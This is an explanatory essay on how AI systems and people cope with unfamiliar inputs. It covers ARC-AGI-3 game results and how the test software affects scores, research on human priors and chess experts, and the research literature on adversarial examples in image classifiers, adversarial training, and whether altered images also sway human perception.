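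Most of the AI systems that have taken the test are large language models, which are trained on text and other data rather than on one game. When the test was released in March 2026, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%. ARC Prize's revised paper in April reported a higher best score of 0.50%.

The score for a level is the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, squared and capped at 100%. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores 1%, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that a system solved one game in 200. A person who needs 15 actions would score only 44%, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, even though people can solve every game.

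The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 attempts by two models that scored below 1%. The models often identified what an action did but didn't combine their observations into a plan. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring.

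The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took one puzzle for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way. Its broad training did some harm here by supplying familiar but wrong interpretations.

Newer models did much better. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another, which used special software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a brief news report, stated that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "hit 100%" with the same kind of software.

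### Why the test software matters

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out the action it chooses. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model keep notes that it has decided to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and it condenses long histories in a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

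| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A plausible explanation is that the model used the extra effort to rediscover what it already knew. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for maximum effort.

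OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the paint puzzle that Opus 4.7 had failed to solve. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and use compaction.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score as 38.3% with these settings and 7.8% without them. That is nearly a fivefold difference, while the difference claimed in OpenAI's title is threefold, so the two comparisons may use different baselines.

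Because the harnesses differ, a low score can reflect lost memory as well as poor reasoning about new situations. A person playing these games remembers why they made their last move. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to those conditions, while the Standard harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies. Both scores depend partly on the software around the model.

Some harnesses contain people's knowledge of the game. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a known environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, much of the skill came from whoever wrote the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

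### Whether the ARC-AGI-3 games were outside the training range

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This is good evidence for step 2 of the argument from variety, that a broadly trained system can build a model of an unfamiliar environment while acting in it.

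It is less clear whether the games lay outside the training range. Their exact contents were hidden, but the format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first of its line developed after that, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did.

Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game before making a move, because the game used common mechanics. On another game, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made the benchmark, thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type. One such game is weak evidence, but it gives some reason for caution, because a game that is new to an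 agent may still resemble its training.

### Language-model agents on websites and with tools

Language models also act as agents outside games, for example by booking flights on websites. Most of these agents learn by imitating experts, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The demonstrations show them successful bookings but not what happens after a wrong click. After a mistake, an agent may reach a page that the demonstrations didn't include and make more mistakes. An agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without an error.

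During training, Zhang and colleagues have the agent propose and try several alternatives to the expert's action at each step of a demonstration, and record what happens. If it enters an invalid date, for instance, it sees the error message. In one version of the method, the agent learns to predict these results before it learns to imitate the expert. In the other, it learns to explain why the expert's choice was better.

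Both versions did better than pure imitation in eight environments, which included websites and tasks with several tools. They also did better on tasks outside the training domain, and could match imitation with half as many expert demonstrations or fewer. This supports the idea that agents cope better with unfamiliar situations if they have learned what their actions lead to. However, the method also exposes agents to more varied situations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from prediction and how much from variety.

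### People without their usual visual cues

People also depend on cues that a designer can remove. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door. A newcomer can guess most of what to do, because ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. They then changed how the game looked and gave different versions to different people. The layout and rewards stayed the same, so the shortest solution was the same length in every version.

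In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, dangerous things looked attractive, the background hid which things were objects, or two ladders no longer looked alike. People finished the original in about two minutes, but needed more than 20 minutes when the researchers removed many of these cues together. Hiding what the objects were hurt people's performance less than hiding more general information, such as which parts of the picture were objects.

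The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on several versions of the game. It was much slower than people on the original, but most of the changes hardly affected it because it started with no information about what ladders or keys are for. People were therefore more brittle than the agent on this test.

Like the agents in HackAtari, the people did badly when they lost information they relied on. But they had learned about ladders and objects over a lifetime in which those cues were dependable, and it took an artificial game to remove so many of them at once. PPO's cue in Pong depended on how one opponent was programmed. This difference helps explain why ordinary changes, such as a new colour scheme, hurt trained agents more often than they hurt people.

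### Chess players who miss a better move

A familiar pattern can also mislead experts when nothing is hidden. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked chess players to find the shortest win in a position with two winning solutions. One was a five-move smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

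Strong players quickly found the smothered mate, and many of them then missed the shorter win in three moves. They said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move win.

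In related experiments, the same researchers estimated that the familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker. The very best players were less affected, so more expertise didn't simply make people more rigid.

GPT-5.5's belief that a new puzzle was Breakout looks similar to the chess players' behavior, since a familiar pattern directed the search in both cases. But the chess players' pattern was on the board and following it still won the game, whereas GPT-5.5 followed a loose resemblance that led to no result. The evidence also differs, because the researchers tracked the players' eyes, while the analysis of GPT-5.5 relied on its written reasoning.

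### Performance at first sight and after learning

A player's score just after a change can lead to a different conclusion than its score after practice. The HackAtari agents were not retrained on the changed games, so their results show only how well their old policies worked there. A DQN agent that fails to cross a road full of parked cars might soon learn to cross it with more training. People kept learning throughout their 15 minutes, so their average score over that time combines their first reaction with their recovery. Reporting the score minute by minute would separate the two.

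Balloch let agents continue training after sudden changes. In one grid world, he trained agents with 11 exploration methods for five million steps, then changed which key opened the door. Scores often dropped sharply and recovered as the agents learned the new rule, but not always to their earlier level. The methods' ranking before the change was a poor predictor of how well they adapted.

How well an agent adapted also depended on the kind of change. One of Balloch's mazes has lava across the shortest route. In one experiment, the lava went from harmless to dangerous. Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it, adapted fully, while PPO did not get back to the best possible score. In another, the lava went from dangerous to safe. PPO eventually found the shortcut across it, but Dreamer never did.

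What Dreamer could observe helps explain its failure. An agent that walks into lava that has become dangerous immediately loses reward. But when dangerous lava becomes safe, an agent that keeps going around it earns the same reward as before, so it can't discover the shorter route without stepping onto the lava. The chess players had a similar problem, because their first solution worked and gave them no sign that they had missed a better one, but the researchers had told them to look for it.

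## Why do tiny changes to an input mislead neural networks?

Image classifiers are convenient for studying worst-case failures because each input is a fixed list of numbers and each output is a label. They also matter for agents, since a delivery robot's policy must process camera images before acting on them.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An ordinary network can correctly label about 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs that it didn't see in training, so it handles new images well when they resemble its training data. But an attacker can make the same network mislabel nearly all of these photographs by changing each pixel's color values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

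### How an attacker finds an adversarial image

During training, an algorithm measures the network's error as a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Moving all the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient reduces the loss.

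The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an attacker can use the same calculation with the roles of the weights and pixels reversed. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Brightening the pixels with a positive gradient and darkening those with a negative one increases the network's error.

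Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, which takes one step of the full permitted size:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient).

Suppose three pixels have brightness 120, 45 and 200, and their gradients are 0.03, −0.002 and 0.0001. With ε = 8, the altered values are 128, 37 and 208. The third pixel changes as much as the first even though it matters much less, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel by less than the limit.

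The gradient is accurate only close to the original image, so a stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel past the limit, the method sets it to the limit. Researchers who compare defences usually run a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack.

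### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The input is a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

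The attacker may move each value by 2/255, or about 0.008. By lowering every value with a positive weight and raising every value with a negative one, the attacker reduces the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

A picture that scored 1 and so counted as a cat now scores −10.8. Each value changed by at most 1% of the scale, but all the changes pushed the score in the same direction.

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel out. The typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is then

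√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The worst-case shift is 388 times as large as the typical random one. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness. Random changes would have to shift the score by about 33 standard deviations to make the network label the cat a dog, and the probability of that is below one in 10²³⁰. A billion noisy copies of the picture would almost certainly produce no errors. The noise would have to be about 66 steps per value for its typical effect on the score to reach 1.

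Random noise is also of little use for training a network to resist these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits, using a large ε of about 64 steps, which still leaves the digits readable. The network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits. After training with random noise of the same size, the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training a larger network on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

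### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail mainly for the same reason as the linear classifier. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Other researchers had suspected instead that deep networks were vulnerable because they were extremely non-linear.

This explanation predicts that one straight step should often be enough to fool a network, and that simple linear models should be vulnerable too. Both predictions were correct. For example, a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of those altered to fool it.

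It also predicts that an attacker can add up more small effects in a larger input. With the same weights and the same ε, a 28 × 28 greyscale image would allow a shift of only 0.06, compared with 11.8 for the larger image. The difference would be smaller if training produced smaller weights for larger images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the explanation's basic assumption of linearity. Many networks compute a function made of many exactly linear pieces. The study found that a photograph and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and that the function was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It concluded that the assumption was false.

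The finding rules out a network that is exactly linear along the whole step, but small effects could still add up, because the slope can change many times along the way and still point downwards throughout. Near-linearity also doesn't explain why the network's weights make it sensitive to these patterns.

### Real but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, then a feature is useful when it tends to be high for cats and low for dogs:

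average of y × f(x) > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose certain pixels tend to be one step brighter than average in photographs of cats and one step darker than average in photographs of dogs. Over thousands of pixels, this faint pattern could identify cats reliably. An attacker with ε = 2 can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern, but can't change the shape of the ears. Ordinary training rewards correct labels regardless of which features the network uses, so it doesn't favor ear shape over the faint pattern. Similarly, PPO relied on the opponent's paddle in Pong, a cue that also worked until someone changed it.

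To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. For example, they might slightly alter a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, giving every image in a class the same new label. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

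If the new network had learned only from visible shapes, it would have called dogs cats and scored close to zero. It scored 43.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing, so the slight alterations must have contained information that also identifies real cats. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, so that shapes no longer consistently matched a particular wrong class, the score rose to 63.3%.

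In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data.

If this explanation is right, attacks should transfer between networks that learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabelled images, which they had made by attacking one network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built against that network.

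### Replies to the fragile-features account

In one of the published replies, Gabriel Goh pointed out that, when the new labels are random, the alterations may also make robust features match the new labels slightly. He found that a network could gain a little accuracy this way. This objection is weaker against the 43.7% result, because in that experiment the robust features pointed to the wrong class.

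Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that did not use fragile features. Networks trained on them didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs, and the attacks didn't transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, but noted that their account would predict this lack of transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

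*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are really useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should learn good general representations of images from them alone. This is a stricter standard than predicting the labels of one data set. The experiment with mislabelled images shows that fragile features meet the weaker standard.

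### Many features in few dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. Two numbers can represent two features without overlap, one along each axis. A third feature has to point somewhere in between, so activating it also partly activates at least one of the others. Researchers use the term "superposition" for packing more features into a layer than it has numbers.

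Packing does little harm on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each by only 0.05. Their combined effect on "cat" is 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which could match the effect of a real cat.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable as packing developed. It drew only tentative conclusions about how far this applied to practical networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They trained small networks to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest total. They could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input, and predict the best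 attack from how the features overlapped.

The attacks found in the experiments closely matched the predicted ones. When the network had enough dimensions to represent every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. How features were packed also affected whether attacks on one network worked on another. Attacks transferred only 5% of the time between networks that arranged their features differently, but 98% of the time when patterns in the data had forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

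The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues limited how many numbers the last stage of a network could use to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then checked whether attacks affected uninvolved classes as the overlaps predicted. For instance, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two numbers but only 0.16 with ten, so overlap in the last stage explained little when there was room for every class. They conclude that packing is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

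Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that tiny changes mislead networks mainly because networks may pack in more features than they have neurons. They used a second network to separate an image classifier's activity into features. Attacked images activated about 351 features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for ordinary images. Classifiers trained to resist attacks were also easier to separate into features, which they interpret as a sign of less packing. But they couldn't vary the packing in a real classifier to see whether its robustness changed, so they couldn't measure how much packing contributes.

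### A theorem about untrained networks

All the experiments so far used trained networks, but Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that networks can be vulnerable before any training. Their theorem covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The weights are random, as they usually are at the start of training, and the sign of the output determines which of two answers the network gives. For a given input, changing it by a single gradient step of limited length reverses the answer with probability at least 95%.

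For typical inputs, the length of this step is roughly the overall size of the image divided by the square root of the number of input values, times a constant that depends on the network's design. For the picture with 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of its size, or about 0.26%, times the constant.

The proof shows that the output starts close to zero, that the slope is steep enough, and that the slope hardly changes nearby. Suppose the output is at most 1 and the slope is at least 0.5. If the slope changes by no more than 1/6 within a distance of 4, it stays at least 1/3. Moving a distance of 4 downhill then reduces the output by at least 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33, which takes it below zero.

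The theorem applies only if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and no layer is much wider than the one before it. The activation function, which each layer applies to its results, must also be smooth. This excludes ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it.

The result supports the near-linearity explanation, since the slope stays almost constant over the step. It also shows that sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't require fragile features, because a random network has learned no features from data. However, a random network's answers are meaningless, and the theorem doesn't cover how training changes its sensitivity. The theorem also doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients. Transfer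 between trained networks therefore needs an explanation that involves what they learned, such as shared fragile features or similar packing.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the most damage possible:

minimum over weights θ of the average of [maximum over changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

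Here L is the loss on image x with correct label y, and δ is the change to the image, which may alter each pixel by at most ε. Suppose a photograph of a ship has a loss of 0.1, but the worst permitted change raises it to 3. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of 3, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss of 0.1 and so has little to correct.

The training algorithm attacks each batch of images using the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, then repeats with new attacks. These attacks can only estimate the maximum loss, so a stronger attack may still succeed later. With the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

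Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last column gives the adversarially trained models' average difference in accuracy on ordinary images relative to the conventional ones.

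| Image collection | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

About half of Bunzel's comparisons used exactly the same network design. Among those comparisons, the difference for CIFAR-100 shrinks to −14.0 points, while the other two differences hardly change.

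The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 75.3% under attack. The best conventional model reached 99.5% on ordinary photographs, so the robust one made about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024, so it may not include the latest progress.

Two of the explanations predict this loss of accuracy. One is that fragile features are useful, so a network that stops using them loses information. The other is that packing lets a small network represent more features, so a network that packs less can represent fewer. The loss therefore doesn't help us choose between the two. It may not be inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces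 one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Larger models have narrowed the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy without closing it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which two AI safety researchers disagreed about whether larger models would eventually close it. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough model capacity and data, because classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network than classifying most images correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the flaws.

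Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to design a model, which they trained on 300 million images. It reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10, 3 points above the previous record. The best model in Bunzel's comparison is only slightly better.

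Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from these curves that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the alterations change what the picture appears to show. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, enough to keep 25,000 of the fast processors available in 2024 busy for about 3,000 years. Their best model used a little over 10²¹.

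This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and better training methods could make it obsolete. For now, the results partly support both sides of the 2018 exchange. More capacity and data help, as Christiano expected, but the amount needed seems impractical even for classifying tiny photographs into ten classes.

A reader of the essay also objected that adversarial training requires designers to specify in advance what an attacker may do. In effect, it widens the training range to include one kind of attack. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps per pixel has not been trained on a sticker that covers a small part of the image and changes those pixels by 200 steps. Critics of the argument from variety similarly objected that designers have to foresee what an agent will meet.

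## Do images altered to mislead networks also mislead people?

An attacker can calculate an adversarial image from a network's weights, but can't do the same for a person because nobody has a complete description of the connections in a person's brain. Researchers instead design altered images to mislead networks, then show them to people to test whether the effect transfers.

There is some reason to expect people to have adversarial examples of their own. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images must also be open to adversarial examples, if the images have enough pixel values. People do misjudge noisy images, so the argument would apply to them. But Veerabadran and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean people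 and networks are vulnerable to the same images.

An image can mislead a person to different degrees. Someone might only see why a machine would call a pattern a bagel. They might misname a picture after a glimpse, or lean towards a wrong answer while still seeing what the picture shows. Or they might see the wrong object even with unlimited time to look. Researchers have reported evidence for each of these effects, but very little for the last.

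### Guessing a machine's answer

Some adversarial images are made from scratch by a search program, which can produce a pattern of stripes or blobs that a network confidently labels "baseball" or "bagel" but that looks like nonsense to most people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named a set of these images, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the names. They ran eight experiments online, most with about 200 people.

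In the first experiment, each person saw 48 patterns and chose between the machine's label and a label picked at random from the other patterns. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, people could choose from all 48 labels, and 88% of participants matched the machine more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images.

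Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data by calculating how often the average person matched the machine:

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
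| Nonsense patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

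People's agreement with the machine was reliable but weak. With 48 labels to choose from, the average person matched the machine on about five of 48 patterns, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched it on half of them. The 88% figure came from a rule that counted people as agreeing if they had at least two matches, and also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people would have counted as agreeing if they had guessed at random.

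How often people agreed with the network also depended on which labels they could choose from. The network had labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Few of the 48 labels suit an orange curve, so a person can reach "volcano" by ruling out the others. Dujmović and colleagues selected ten patterns and gave people four labels for each, the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were drawn at random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also suited the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

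How often people agreed with the network also depended on which patterns were used. Dujmović and colleagues showed people five patterns for each class and had them pick the one that looked least like that class. Agreement between people and the network on these patterns was below chance, although the network was as confident about them as about the others. Another experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network did so only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were suitable.

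Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to draw people away from the network's answer, so these low figures probably understate how often people would agree with it under neutral conditions. But the network's options included the same competing labels, along with about a thousand others, and it still labelled the pattern "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. It must have used something in the pattern that people don't use.

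Zhou and Firestone's explanation for the network's strange answers is that an image classifier must pick one of its labels for every input. It can't say that a cloud looks like a dog without being one, as a person can. Its last step also turns modest differences in score into near-certainty, so its reported confidence may exaggerate how much it differs from a group of people who favor the same label. This explains some of the confidence, but not why the network ranks "volcano" above "table lamp" when people don't.

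### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

The people who guessed the machine's labels had not mistaken one object for another. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would make that mistake if they had very little time. In each session, a person sorted photographs into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. The 38 participants each completed between 140 and 950 trials.

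People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small additional effect easier to detect. A brief display also gives the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The networks in the study had no such feedback, so the time limit made human vision more like theirs.

Elsayed and colleagues designed each altered image to fool ten networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also placed a blurring stage in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. They used a perturbation size of ε = 32, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to notice. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks outside those ten.

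For comparison, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but it no longer fit the picture. The upside-down version changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables, but only borderline for spiders and snakes.

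People may have made more mistakes only because the alteration made a dog harder to recognise, not because it made the dog look more like a cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials on which both answers were wrong. For example, they used a slightly larger ε of 40 to alter a photograph of an aeroplane so that networks would call it a dog, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. In all three pairs of classes, people chose the attack's target class more than half the time, which is good evidence that the alteration pushed them towards that class.

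Accuracy fell only slightly, by less than 10% according to Dujmović and colleagues. Veerabadran and colleagues, who appear to report the same data, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the additional errors compared with the upside-down version. Some images had a larger effect. Four of the six people who glimpsed one altered image of a spider called it a snake, although six people are too few to establish how well that image would work in general.

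A change of 32 steps might also hide parts of the picture that people need. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people who had no time limit. They still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The time limit can't explain this difference, so the researchers accept that hidden detail may account for part of the original effect.

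### Small changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used changes of only 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. People rarely misname a picture under these conditions, so the researchers instead showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a certain class. Both copies showed the subject of the photograph equally well, so recognizing it didn't help people choose.

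Suppose the photograph shows an omelette. The researchers alter one copy so that networks label it "cat" and the other so that networks label it "truck". In some blocks of trials they ask people which copy is more cat-like, and in others which is more truck-like. People's choices shifted with the question, towards the copy that networks would have chosen. If people had simply preferred the sharper or less noisy copy, they would have chosen the same one both times.

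Two other experiments used more natural questions, but their results were easier to explain in other ways. In one, people compared two photographs of a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to networks and the other altered to look less like one. They might have chosen the clearer picture. In the other, people compared two copies of the same photograph, one with an attack added and the other with the attack's mirror image added. The attacked copy looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people were not choosing by distortion.

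Each of the three experiments had just under 400 participants and used four target classes or pairs of classes. People's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks' for every class or pair. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted copy 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the experiment with two cats, and 5 to 7 points more in the other two. The bias grew with ε but was already statistically reliable at ε = 2.

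People would seldom notice a change of that size. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports that people almost always missed minimal alterations to an image and detected larger ones only some of the time. According to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), people in the 2023 study typically felt that their choices were arbitrary. This feeling doesn't count against the result, because psychologists have often found that people's choices reflect signals too weak for them to notice.

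### What a choice rate of 52% means

At ε = 2, people who compared attacks aimed at two different classes chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the 2023 study, gives a similar figure in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a bias of "2 to 3%".

A small effect can be reliable. If someone makes 100 choices by tossing a coin, the typical deviation from 50 is 5, so chance easily explains a result of 52. In 10,000 choices the typical deviation from 5,000 is 50, so a result of 5,200 is off by four times that amount. Pooling many choices from several hundred people can therefore reveal a lean too small to detect in any one of them.

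People would choose the predicted copy 52% of the time if the alteration determined 4% of their choices and they guessed on the other 96%, since 4% + 48% = 52%. A network that the researchers had not used to build the attacks chose the predicted copy on 85.3% of trials. By the same calculation, the alteration determined about 71% of its choices.

Inattention can't account for much of the difference. Some people may have guessed without paying attention, which would pull the average towards 50%. But even if people had ignored the pictures on a quarter of the trials, their rate on the rest would have been only 52.7%.

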